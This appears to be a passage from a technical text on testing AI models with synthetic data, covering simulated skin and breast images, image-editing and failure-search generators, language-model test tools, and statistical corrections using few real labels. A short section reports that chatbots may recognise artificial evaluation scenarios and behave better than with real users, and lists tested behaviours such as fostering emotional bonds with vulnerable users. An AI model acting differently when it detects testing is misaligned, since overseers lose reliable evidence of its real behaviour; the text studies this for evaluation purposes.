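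*S-SYNTH* (Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2024) varied one property at a time in simulated skin. The software builds layers of skin with blood vessels and hair, grows a lesion from a single cell, and calculates how light would scatter through the result. The share of melanosomes, the granules that contain pigment, determines how dark the skin is. The tested models had to outline the lesion, and the simulation provides the correct outline.

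The researchers generated 19,965 test images, varying the melanosomes in 9,075 of them. Models trained on real photographs outlined lesions less accurately in these images as the skin became darker. Their accuracy also fell as skin became darker in real photographs, but it was higher than on the simulated images. The simulation therefore correctly showed that accuracy falls with darker skin, but understated how well the models worked overall.

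This kind of test avoids the confounding by camera and lighting that can affect collected photographs. But S-SYNTH doesn't simulate any particular disease, so it can't show whether a model misses melanomas on dark skin.

Wiedeman and colleagues, whose newer dataset has 9,000 simulated breast images, argue that simulators are better than generators trained on patient data, because those generators can reproduce the data's biases and labelling errors. They add that synthetic data are most needed where such biases exist. This is a good argument for subgroups defined by a physical property that scientists understand, such as breast density or skin pigment. It is much weaker for groups defined by ethnicity or income, because a simulator can vary only what its builders have modelled, and nobody knows all the ways in which these groups' scans differ from other people's.

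Real data can help show that a simulator is accurate even if they don't include the rare subgroup. The software behind M-SYNTH had earlier reproduced the result of a clinical study that compared two types of breast X-ray in hundreds of women. This is good evidence that the software captures differences between imaging methods, but a particular AI model may still be affected by details that the simulated images get wrong.

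### Editing real photographs

An image editor changes one thing in a real picture, so nobody has to model the whole scene. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automated this for photographs. One model captions a labelled photograph. A language model then changes a single element of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or another object. Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph to match the new caption while keeping everything else as close as possible to the original.

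The edited picture keeps the original label. To keep that label correct, the software discards caption edits that are too close in meaning to the labelled object. In one example, after an edit replaced the huskies pulling a dog sled with schnauzers, ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, no longer recognised the sled.

The researchers edited photographs of 15 kinds of object from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, by changing the photographs' captions and having an image generator redraw them. ResNet-50's accuracy was 79.9% on the originals and 74.0% on the edited versions. As a control, they had the generator redraw the photographs without changing the captions. Accuracy stayed at 79.9%, so redrawing alone didn't cause the fall.

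Wrong labels might have caused much of ResNet-50's fall in accuracy. Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited pictures and judged that the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. In one faulty edit, a typewriter labeled "space bar" became a stapler, which has no space bar. Prabhu and colleagues argue that such mistakes are too rare to matter much, but the fall in accuracy is also small. If ResNet-50 were as accurate as before on the 95% with valid labels and marked wrong on the rest, its accuracy would be 0.95 × 79.9% = 75.9%. Bad labels could therefore account for about 4 of the 5.9 points lost.

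Editing pictures of people can also introduce stereotypes. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. The researchers removed the pictures they found objectionable. If a model fails on a picture edited in this way, the tester can't tell whether the occupation, the gender or the race was responsible. A generator asked for an elderly person may also draw a stereotype of old age, and a model's accuracy on such pictures could differ greatly from its accuracy on photos of real elderly people.

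### Keeping a chest drain while removing the disease

Edits to medical images need tighter control because diseases and their treatments tend to appear together. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a drain. A model trained to detect the condition may learn to detect the drain instead. It would fail on patients whose lungs have recovered but who still have a drain, and a dataset may contain few such patients.

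An image generator can learn the same association. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) found that LANCE could remove drains and other devices when prompted to remove only the disease. Their own method uses two outlines drawn on the X-ray, an "edit" mask covering the pneumothorax and a "keep" mask covering the drain.

RadEdit uses a diffusion model trained on chest X-rays. It first adds noise to the original X-ray in steps and records what it added. It then removes the noise step by step, following a new description, such as one of a healthy lung. At each step it does three things:

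- Inside the edit mask, it steers the image strongly towards the description.
- Outside that mask, it lets the image adjust without any description, which avoids a visible seam.
- Inside the keep mask, it restores the original content.

The edit removed the pneumothorax, so the correct label for the edited image is "no pneumothorax". A classifier still reported the condition in such images, which indicates that it had been detecting drains. The researchers also tested models that outline the lungs. They added disease to X-rays of healthy lungs and kept the original outline as the correct answer. LANCE was unsuitable for this because it moved the edges of the lungs, so the original outline no longer fitted.

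RadEdit depends on good masks and assumes that the feature to remove and the feature to keep mostly occupy different parts of the image. That assumption is reasonable for a drain, but the method would not work for an attribute such as age, which can affect the whole X-ray.

### Generators that search for failures

In the methods above, a person or a language model chooses the edit. Newer test generators use the tested model's own output to find changes that make it fail. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, present Detect, a tool that uses an image generator with thousands of numerical controls. Many of these affect a single visible feature, such as a person's eyebrows. Detect finds the controls that most affect the tested model's output and changes them one at a time. A second model, which can interpret images and text, then classifies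 the changed feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task.

Changing features that are irrelevant to detecting glasses, such as eyebrows and sunlight, lowered a glasses-detection model's confidence and in some cases made it give the wrong answer. The controls used to change these features are better separated than another set in the same generator, scoring 0.75 against 0.54 on a measure of separation. They are still not fully independent, so changing one feature may slightly alter another.

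*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, a tool that starts from random noise instead of an existing picture. HyNeA attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model and adjusts that network until the tested model makes the desired mistake. It needs no examples of similar failures. The team reports that it found 20–100% more relevant failures than existing generators in a similar amount of time.

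Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* that searching for failures steers the generator towards rare and difficult images, which may no longer match their labels. If a picture of a "dog" is ambiguous enough, a classifier that rejects the label may be right. Their method, RiskyDiff, therefore rewards images for matching the label as well as for fooling the classifier. It measures the match with CLIP, the model that AdaVision uses to match text with images. CLIP can also misjudge unusual examples, so a person should check any failure before counting it.

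### A worked example: plates in the grass

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested whether a classifier trained on ImageNet would fail to recognise plates lying in grass. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images of a plate in the grass, and the classifier recognised only 2% of them correctly.

Stable Diffusion's plates were almost all empty, while ImageNet's usually have food on them, so the result may support the hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. To separate the effect of the grass from that of the empty plates, the researchers needed pictures of plates in grass that otherwise looked like ImageNet's.

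They used a technique called Textual Inversion, which adds a new "word" to an image generator's vocabulary using example pictures. The generator represents each word as a list of numbers. Textual Inversion leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only the new word's numbers until prompts containing the word produce pictures like the examples. After creating a word from ImageNet's photographs of plates, the researchers could prompt the generator for that kind of plate in the grass. They used CLIP to discard pictures that didn't seem to show the object or the requested setting.

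| Generated pictures | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plate in the grass, ordinary prompt | 2% |
| Plate, learned word | 90% |
| Plate in the grass, learned word | 75% |
| Empty plate, learned word | 6% |

Grass lowered accuracy by 15 points, but empty plates lowered it much more. The researchers then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, to confirm that the missing food was the main cause of the errors.

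The generated pictures showed the researchers what to test, and the failure was so large that a few real examples were enough to confirm it. If the classifier recognised 90% of empty plates, the chance of its missing three different ones in a row would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Without the generated pictures, the researchers might have photographed only empty plates in grass and concluded that the grass caused the failure.

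Filtering with CLIP removes wrongly labelled pictures, but it can also remove unusual ones that are correctly labelled, which a tester looking for failures may need. The researchers set the threshold for each kind of object so that 80% of ImageNet's validation photographs would pass. Of the pictures generated without any special setting, 92.6% passed, so by CLIP's measure they were more typical of their labels than real photographs are.

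### Test inputs written by language models

Text is easier to generate than images, and people wrote test cases by hand before language models were good enough to do it. CheckList (2020) uses templates that let a tester change one word, such as a person's name, and check that the answer stays the same. AdaTest (2022) added a language model that generates more tests like those the tested model has failed, and a person decides which are valid.

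*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) describes how to create new examples from a single mistake. In the paper's example, a small model that classifies the mood of a text labels a message from somebody "so dejected" as positive, with 94% confidence. A person or a larger language model suggests a cause, here that the small model mishandles uncommon words for sadness. The same person or model then writes new examples to match, including one about "despairing farmers" whose crops are dying, and supplies the correct labels.

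Lippmann and colleagues used the examples to retrain models, not to test them. On average, confident mistakes fell by 22% with examples from GPT-3.5 and by 16% with examples from people. The improvement is indirect evidence that the examples captured real weaknesses. The examples would need checking before being used as test cases, because a text that its writer meant to be negative may seem neutral to other readers.

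Many questions about chatbots have no single correct answer that a writer could supply in advance. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool from Anthropic that instead has a language model judge the tested model's behaviour afterwards. The user describes the behaviour to look for, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and can add example conversations. Bloom then works in four stages:

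1. A language model expands the description into a detailed account of the behaviour.
2. It invents scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out, each with a setting and a simulated user.
3. It plays the user, and any software tools in the scenario, in a conversation with the tested model.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. To check the method, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to behave in one of ten unusual ways, such as becoming increasingly cheerful. Bloom clearly distinguished nine of the ten from the same models without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. On 40 conversations that the researchers also scored by hand, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed closely with their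 scores (rank correlation 0.86), though they had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of the models that did best.

Bloom can be used to generate hypotheses about subgroups of users. In tests of an ordinary Claude model, its written summary described inappropriate emotional bonding, particularly with users who seemed isolated and vulnerable. Testing that properly would require running the same conversations with users who differ only in being less isolated. Bloom normally invents new scenarios on each run, and Gupta and colleagues warn that it is poorly suited to changing exactly one word between cases. It also supports fixed, single-message prompts, which would suit this comparison better.

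A chatbot may also recognise that a scenario is artificial and behave better than it would with a real user. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes attempts to reduce this in Petri, a related tool that explores a model's behaviour more broadly. A classifier checks each message before the tested model receives it and requests a rewrite if the message is implausible. The researchers also rewrote the scenarios by hand, adding realistic details and making opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. The median reduction in how often Claude models said they were being tested was 37% with the classifier, 22% with the rewritten scenarios and 47% with both.

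These figures count only suspicions that a model put into words. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models overlooked them. A lower failure rate on more realistic scenarios can therefore result from models missing the chance to misbehave.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

One valid case is enough to show that a failure can occur. If an X-ray shows a drain but no pneumothorax, could have come from a real patient and is correctly labelled, then a model that reports a pneumothorax has made a mistake, no matter how rare such patients are or how long the tester searched. That may be all a developer needs to start fixing the problem or collecting real examples.

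Almost every model makes some mistakes in every large group, so finding a few isn't enough to confirm a failure hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis requires estimating how often the model fails, using cases that occur in realistic proportions.

As with AdaVision, searches for failures can't provide that estimate. Yu and colleagues compared three generators designed to produce images that a given classifier would get wrong. These are the classifiers' error rates on the images made for ImageNet categories:

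| Generator | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | 12.5% | 15.0% | 11.4% |
| AdvDiffuser | 65.1% | 51.2% | 68.9% |
| RiskyDiff | 71.5% | 68.2% | 71.4% |

The same ResNet-50 model had error rates ranging from 12.5% to 71.5% across the tests. These rates measure how effective each generator is at finding the model's mistakes, or how often its images have wrong labels. They don't estimate how often ResNet-50 would fail in use.

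Language-model tests have the same limitation. Gupta and colleagues compared altered and ordinary models on growing cheerfulness, and the average scores differed by about 6 points when some models played the user but by 1 point when GPT-5 did. Anthropic calls the share of Petri's scenarios that could elicit a given behaviour "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to compare models instead of interpreting the scores as absolute rates.

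A simulator can do better if the tester knows how common each kind of case is. As when combining results from several groups, the tester weights the failure rate on each kind by its share of real cases. Suppose that a model misses 40% of simulated tumours with a radius of 5 mm, 20% of those of 7 mm and 10% of those of 9 mm:

| Mix of tumours (5, 7 and 9 mm) | Calculation | Tumours missed |
|---|---|---|
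| Equal numbers of each | (40% + 20% + 10%)/3 | 23% |
| All patients: 10%, 30%, 60% | 4% + 6% + 6% | 16% |
| Subgroup: 50%, 30%, 20% | 20% + 6% + 2% | 28% |

A simulated dataset with equal numbers of each size, as M-SYNTH has for fatty breasts, would give 23%, which is wrong for both populations. With the right proportions of each size, the model's miss rate is 12 percentage points higher in the subgroup, even though the model is equally likely to miss a tumour of a given size in either population. The tester may be able to get these proportions from a cancer registry, without any images from the subgroup.

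The failure rates for each size would still come from simulated images, and weighting can't correct them. S-SYNTH's images were harder for the tested models than real photographs. If simulation raises the failure rate by the same amount in every group, the difference between groups will still be right, although both rates will be too high. If it raises the rate only in the subgroup, the test will show a gap that doesn't exist.

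## Checking and correcting synthetic results with real examples

A few dozen real members of a subgroup are usually too few to test a model on, but they can show that a synthetic test is badly wrong. They can also be used to correct an estimate made from synthetic data. For either purpose, the tester has to keep these real examples out of the generator's training data.

### Why generators look good on their own training data

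*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) studies artificial cases of the rarer of two outcomes, such as death after surgery. Researchers often add such cases to training data with methods like SMOTE, which places each artificial case between two real ones. For example, from two patients who died, aged 70 and 74, SMOTE might create one aged 71, with every other value also a quarter of the way from the first patient's to the second's.

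The usual check finds the most similar real patient in the training data and counts the artificial patient as valid if the real one had the rare outcome. But the most similar patient is often one of the two that SMOTE used to create the artificial one, and both of those had the rare outcome, so the check is biased toward calling artificial patients valid. Hassanat and colleagues prove that more data doesn't remove this bias. As the dataset grows, an artificial patient gets closer to its two sources and to the other real patients at the same rate, so the chance that a source is the nearest never shrinks to zero.

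They also prove that no calculation based only on the training data and the generator's output can catch every bad generator. Suppose a subgroup makes up 0.1% of the population and the training data hold 200 people. The chance that the data include anyone from the subgroup is at most 20%. If they include no one from it, the data look the same whether every member has the disease or none does. A tester would need about 1,000 more random records to expect one member of the subgroup.

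### Fitting on one half and checking against the other

The remedy is to split the real records of each outcome at random into halves A and B, fit the generator to half A, and find each artificial patient's nearest neighbour in half B. The score is the share of artificial patients whose nearest neighbour had the common outcome. Hassanat and colleagues average this score over five random splits. When half B is large, the neighbour is almost identical to the artificial patient, so the score approaches the average probability that a real person with an artificial patient's characteristics has the common outcome.

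To test the method, the researchers hid many of the real rare cases in four datasets and ran the generators on the rest. They then scored the artificial cases using the hidden ones as the reference. On average, the split test's scores differed from these reference scores by 0.04 to 0.05, while the usual check's scores differed by 0.13 to 0.59.

They applied both checks to as many as 91 methods, counting a score below 0.10 as a pass. They also put real rare cases through the split test, as if a generator had produced them:

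| Dataset | Methods passing the usual check | Methods passing the split test | Median split score, artificial cases | Split score, real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 30 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Deaths after lung surgery | 14 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 19 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Credit-card fraud | 56 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Real cases also failed the split test, with nearly the same scores as the artificial cases. In the heart disease data, 15% of people developed the disease within ten years, and most of them resembled people who didn't. A high score therefore doesn't mean the artificial cases are unrealistic.

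Hassanat and colleagues want scores near zero because they are judging data for training a classifier. A synthetic test set should instead score about the same as real cases. A score near zero would mean it contained only textbook cases, and a model tested on them would look better than it is. SMOTEFUNA, an earlier method from the same research group, seems to have this fault. It keeps an artificial case only if the nearest training record has the rare outcome, so its cases pass the usual check by design. Its split scores were 0.31 for diabetes and 0.49 for heart disease, well below those of real cases.

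The split test gives inflated scores when half B is small. With only 35 real rare cases in that half, the score was 0.28 too high for diabetes and 0.53 too high for a dataset of spam emails, because so few rare cases were available as nearest neighbours. The bias became negligible at about 134 cases for diabetes and 900 for spam. Real cases put through the same procedure also get inflated scores, so comparing them with artificial cases is still informative.

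Splitting 20 subgroup members in half leaves only ten to fit the generator and ten to check it. Rotation makes better use of them. The tester fits five generators, each to 16 members, and compares each generator's output with the four members left out, a different four each time. Each real record is then used once to check a generator that was not trained on it. In the intensive-care study, the reference patients had also been used to train the generator.

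### Checks within each subgroup

Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, propose a framework for checking synthetic survey respondents, which are language models that answer questions as imagined people. They ask researchers to name the subgroups in advance and make four comparisons with real people in each:

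- the average answer
- the spread of answers
- the effect of changes in wording or question order
- the relationships between answers

Language models often reproduce a group's average opinion but give answers that vary too little, so a matching average is weak evidence that the rest of the distribution matches. Kutzner and colleagues therefore treat both too little and too much variation as failures, and recommend setting the acceptable difference before looking at the results.

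Most of these comparisons also apply to patient records. With 25 real records from a roughly normal distribution, the measured standard deviation has a margin of error of about 28%, so testers will usually notice if a generator halves the spread. The relationship between a patient's characteristics and the label matters most for testing a model, but a few real records can reveal only large errors in it. If a blood marker has a correlation of 0.6 with disease in the synthetic records and none in the real subgroup, 25 real records will reveal the difference about nine times in ten, but they usually won't if the real correlation is 0.4.

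Kutzner and colleagues also recommend comparing synthetic respondents with a simple baseline, such as the average for each demographic group. In a subgroup test, the equivalent baseline is the assumption that the model is as accurate in the subgroup as it is overall. A synthetic estimate is worth using only if it comes closer to the real results than this baseline does.

### Whether generated cases have the requested attributes

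Generated cases that lack the requested attributes make a failure look smaller, just as mislabelled group membership does. If only 70% of the cases belong to the requested subgroup and the model performs normally on the rest, a 20-point failure will look like a 14-point one. Generators of tabular data can set the requested columns exactly, but the other columns may contradict them, as in a record of a pregnant 85-year-old.

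A classifier can check the attributes of thousands of synthetic images, but when it finds many mismatches, as in the Maastricht CT study, the errors may come from either the classifier or the generator. A tester can find out which by running the classifier on held-out real images from patients of known age. If the classifier gets only 35% of those ages right, it is probably the source of the errors, whereas 90% would suggest that the generator is.

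People can also review a sample of the generated cases for wrong attributes, wrong labels and impossible details. This requires no real examples from the subgroup, so only the reviewers' time limits the sample size. Finding no faults in 300 cases rules out a fault rate above about 1%. However, a case can have the right attributes and label and still be easier or harder for the model than a real one.

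### What 20 or 30 real examples can rule out

The most direct check is to run the model on the real members held back from the generator and compare its accuracy with the synthetic estimate. Suppose the synthetic estimate is 85%, with negligible sampling error. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects it if the model gets 13 or fewer of 20 real examples right, 21 or fewer of 30, or 78 or fewer of 100. These are the chances of detecting that 85% is too high:

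| True accuracy | 20 real examples | 30 real examples | 100 real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 21% | 33% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 57% | 97% |
| 65% | 58% | 78% | over 99% |
| 60% | 75% | 91% | over 99% |

With 30 real examples, the tester will probably notice if the synthetic estimate is 20 points too high, but will miss a 10-point error two times in three. Suppose the model gets 25 of the 30 right, or 83%, which is close to the synthetic estimate. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 66% to 93%, so the model could still be doing much worse on the subgroup than the synthetic estimate suggests.

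If a tester tries several generators and keeps the one that best matches the 30 real examples, the tester can no longer use those examples as an independent check, because some generators will match them by luck.

### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can use real examples to correct a result as well as to accept or reject it. Prediction-powered inference uses them to correct an inexpensive measurement made on many other real records. Suppose a hospital has 2,050 scans from one subgroup, and a cardiologist has labelled 50 of them. A second model can label all 2,050 at almost no cost. For each scan, let the proxy score *g* be 1 if the tested model agrees with the second model, and 0 otherwise. Let *y* be 1 if the tested model agrees with the cardiologist, and 0 otherwise. We know *y* only for the 50 scans the cardiologist labelled.

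estimate = (average *g* on unlabelled scans) + (average of *y* − *g* on labelled scans)

The expected value of the first part is the true average of *g*, which may be far from the tested model's accuracy. The second part estimates that accuracy minus the average of *g*. Adding the two parts cancels the average of *g*, so the expected value of the sum is the true accuracy, however bad the second model is.

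For example, suppose the average *g* is 86% on the 2,000 unlabelled scans and 88% on the 50 labelled ones, and the cardiologist finds that the tested model was right on 80% of the labelled scans. The proxy was 8 points too high on those scans, so the corrected estimate is 86% − 8 points = 78%. The labelled scans were slightly easier than the rest by the proxy's measure, so the measured 80% is probably a little high.

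How far the estimate should move depends on how well the proxy tracks the truth. A weight λ controls this:

estimate = average labelled *y* + λ × (average unlabelled *g* − average labelled *g*)

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary accuracy on the labelled scans. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) presents an equivalent formula, which gives an unbiased estimate for any weight fixed in advance, even if the proxy is biased.

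The best weight minimises the variance. With *n* labelled and *N* unlabelled scans, the variance is:

Var(*y*)/*n* − 2λ Cov(*y*, *g*)/*n* + λ² Var(*g*)(1/*n* + 1/*N*)

This is smallest when λ = Cov(*y*, *g*)/[Var(*g*)(1 + *n*/*N*)], where it equals:

(Var(*y*)/*n*) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*)]

Here ρ is the correlation between *y* and *g*. If the true accuracy is 80%, Var(*y*) is 0.16, and 50 labels alone give a standard error of √(0.16/50) = 5.7 points. With ρ = 0.7 and 2,000 unlabelled scans, the expression in square brackets is 1 − 0.49/1.025 = 0.522. The standard error falls to 4.1 points. To get the same standard error from labels alone, the cardiologist would have to label 50/0.522 ≈ 96 scans.

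This could determine whether a test can detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, which takes about 86 labels. The gain depends heavily on the correlation, though. The 50 labels would be as informative as 66 if ρ = 0.5, and as informative as 238 if ρ = 0.9.

Using λ = 1 with a poor proxy can be worse than ignoring the proxy. When *y* and *g* have the same variance and unlabelled records are plentiful, it is worse if their correlation is below 0.5. Estimating λ from the data largely avoids this problem, but the estimate is noisy when labels are few. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, the tuned method beats the labels alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 labels and 0.24 for 20.

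### The records that the correction needs

Song and colleagues list three conditions for the basic method. The labelled and unlabelled records must come from the same population, so the tester should choose at random which ones to label. Every record must include the information that the second model needs. The second model must not have been trained on the records in the test. If it has, its errors on the labelled records will be unusually small, the correction will be too weak, and the confidence interval will be too narrow. A team with no outside model can train one on some of the labelled records, use it only on the others, and repeat with different records held out.

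The second model can train on synthetic data, because the correction doesn't require that model to be accurate. This is safer than testing directly on a generator's output. If the synthetic data are poor, the proxy will correlate weakly with the truth and save few labels, but the estimate will still be unbiased.

For a rare subgroup, the most demanding condition is the need for unlabelled members. Scans from other patients can't replace them, because the average proxy score among other patients doesn't describe the subgroup. With 50 labels and a correlation of 0.7, the benefit depends on the number of unlabelled members as follows:

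| Unlabelled members of the subgroup | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 points | 50 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 66 |
| 200 | 4.4 | 82 |
| 2,000 | 4.1 | 96 |

The method suits the roughly 760 unlabelled Black patients in MIMIC-IV-ECHO. If a cardiologist graded 50 of them and a proxy had a correlation of 0.7, the result would be about as precise as grading 92 without the proxy. The method would not help with American Indian patients in TMED-2, because the dataset has no scans of them to score.

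The tester also has to measure the proxy's error within the subgroup. A second model may overstate accuracy by 2 points for most patients and 15 points for the subgroup, so a correction estimated from all patients would leave most of the subgroup's error. Language models used as judges can also vary in reliability across a test set, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows separate corrections for different parts of the set.

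### Sorting by the proxy before labelling

A tester can get most of the same benefit from a simpler procedure. Suppose the tested model agrees with the second model on 80% of the scans. If the true accuracy is also 80% and the correlation is 0.7, the tested model is right on 94% of the scans where the two agree and 24% of those where they disagree. The cardiologist labels 40 random scans from the first group and 10 from the second. The tester then combines the results using the groups' shares:

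0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 24% = 80%

The variance is 0.8² × 0.94 × 0.06/40 + 0.2² × 0.24 × 0.76/10 = 0.00163, which gives a standard error of 4.0 points. This matches the standard error from prediction-powered inference, but requires no correction or fitted weight. A random sample of 50 scans might include 6 disagreements or 14, and fixing the number at 10 removes this source of error.

Proxies that give finer scores let the tester sort the records into more groups, called strata. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* on three datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers and on answers from 19 question-answering systems. In their main experiments, people labelled a quarter of the items, spread evenly over ten strata. Adding the best fixed correction to this design reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

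Labelling more heavily where the results vary most can help further, and *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) gives a method for choosing what to label when comparing groups. But Liu and colleagues found that uneven labelling could increase the error when the automatic scores were confident and the human answers varied. This is likely in a suspected subgroup, because the second model may be confidently wrong about the same people as the tested model. When early labels determined where to collect later ones, ordinary 95% intervals for the 19 systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

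### When a proxy can save at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on these savings in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge, here the second model, is no more accurate than the tested model, no unbiased way of combining the judge's scores with real labels can reduce the number of real labels needed by more than half.

An example with yes-or-no answers shows why. Suppose both models are right on 90 of 100 scans and never make a mistake on the same one, which is the best case for the judge. They disagree on 20 scans, and each model is wrong on ten of these, so a disagreement doesn't show which one made the mistake. The squared correlation between proxy and truth is 0.44. With unlimited unlabelled scans, each label then gives as much information as 1/(1 − 0.44) = 1.8 labels would without the judge. As both models' accuracy approaches 100%,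 this figure rises towards a limit of 2. The correlation of 0.7 in the earlier example is therefore about the highest such a judge could reach.

The judge can save more labels if it is better than the tested model. If the tested model is right for 60% of a subgroup, the judge is right for 95%, and they never make the same mistake, each label is as useful as about 5.4 labels without the judge. This could happen when a large, slow model judges a small one that runs on a hospital's own equipment. In practice, models often share mistakes. With yes-or-no answers, the proxy counts a shared mistake as a correct answer. Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on two benchmarks for language models, MMLU and MT-Bench. The judge saved more than half the labels only when one of the best models of the time judged a much weaker one.

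They also show that a judge that often agrees with experts isn't necessarily safe to use without correction. A judge that agrees with the true score in 85% of cases can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points, because its errors may all go in the same direction.

### Using wholly synthetic records

In prediction-powered inference, the records are real and only the labels are artificial. Wholly synthetic records are harder to use. If a generator draws them independently, they aren't tied to particular labelled patients, so they can't show whether the labelled sample was unusually easy or hard.

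Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, connect synthetic records to real ones by generating each synthetic record from one real record. They study collections of text in which people have labelled only a few documents. A language model reads each real document, writes a new one like it, and labels both. If a real document is unusual, the synthetic one may be unusual in the same way.

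The researchers combine the data using the generalised method of moments. For a simple average, this works much like the weighted correction above. It compares the synthetic partners of the labelled documents with those of all the documents, then adjusts the result from the human labels depending on how closely real and synthetic values vary together. If the real and synthetic values are unrelated, the adjustment shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so useless synthetic data do no harm in large samples.

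Byun and colleagues tested the method on four questions, such as how hedging words affect the perceived politeness of a request, using two types of regression for each. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic texts. The method had the lowest mean squared error in all eight cases, with reductions of more than 50% when labels were scarcest. Adding synthetic texts always gave better results than using only GPT-4o's labels for the real texts. Estimates based only on GPT-4o's labels or its synthetic texts were badly biased.

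The experiments estimated relationships in text, not a model's accuracy in a subgroup. The method still needs unlabelled members of the subgroup, since every synthetic record starts from a real one. Its statistical guarantee applies to large samples, and the researchers warn that with very few labels, the confidence intervals may contain the true value less often than they should.

### Borrowing the error from related tasks

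When a subgroup has no usable real records, a tester can check the same generator's errors on other groups. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, use such errors to build a confidence interval. Each past task is an estimate for which both real and synthetic data exist, and its gap is the real result minus the synthetic one.

The method assumes that the new task and the past ones are exchangeable, as if they had all been drawn at random from the same pool. With 19 past tasks and one new one, the new gap is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it is the smallest or the largest is 2/20, or 10%. Adding the smallest and largest past gaps to the new synthetic estimate therefore gives a 90% interval. If the estimate is 84% and the past gaps range from −9 to +3 points, the interval runs from 75% to 87%. A 95% interval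 requires at least 39 past tasks.

This interval covers the accuracy that a real test set like the earlier ones would have shown. Covering the model's true accuracy takes a wider interval, which allows for sampling error in both the past gaps and the new synthetic estimate. Tan and Zrnic tested that version on two kinds of opinion survey, with language models in place of respondents, and on an automatic judge's estimates of how often people prefer one chatbot to others. The naive intervals treat the artificial answers as real:

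| Quantity | Target coverage | Naive intervals | Intervals with borrowed gaps | Typical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards social groups, from 0 to 100 | 85% | 3% | 97% | 30 points |
| Approval of the US president, by party and region | 80% | 0% | 100% | 44 and 20 points |
| Chatbots' win rates | 90% | 19% | 100% | 7 points |

The intervals were reliable, but those for the surveys were too wide to detect most failures. The win-rate intervals were narrower, but the judge was scoring real conversations, so they don't show how precise a test on wholly synthetic records would be. Coverage was also higher than necessary. The simpler version, which covers only the result of a real test set, narrowed the win-rate intervals from 7 points to 3 and covered 92% of the results.

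To apply this to subgroups, a tester could treat the common groups as past tasks and the rare one as the new task. Exchangeability would then be doubtful, because the generator had much more data on the common groups and its errors there are probably smaller. To make the comparison fairer, the tester could hide all but 20 of each common group's records, refit the generator, and measure the gap against the hidden records, much as Hassanat and colleagues hid real cases to test their check.

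Groups with equally little data can still differ in other ways. The guarantee holds on average over tasks drawn from the pool, so the intervals can reach 90% coverage overall even if they always fail for one unusual group. As with pooling, a subgroup that a tester suspected in advance may well be the unusual one. Bi and colleagues call the harm from borrowing across dissimilar sources "negative transfer". Tan and Zrnic offer a version that gives more weight to similar tasks. Its guarantee weakens as the tasks become less alike, and the tester has to judge their similarity without data from the new task.

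Even a small real sample can help check and correct a synthetic estimate. The tester can calculate one 95% interval from the real records and another from the synthetic estimate with borrowed gaps, then keep only the overlap. Each interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time, so the overlap contains it at least 90% of the time if the assumptions hold. With 25 correct answers out of 30, the real interval is 66% to 93%. If the synthetic interval is 72% to 88%, the overlap is also 72% to 88%, and all of the extra precision depends on the assumption about related tasks. If the synthetic interval were 94% to 99%, the two wouldn't overlap, and the tester would have good reason to distrust the synthetic estimate and rely on the 30 real examples.
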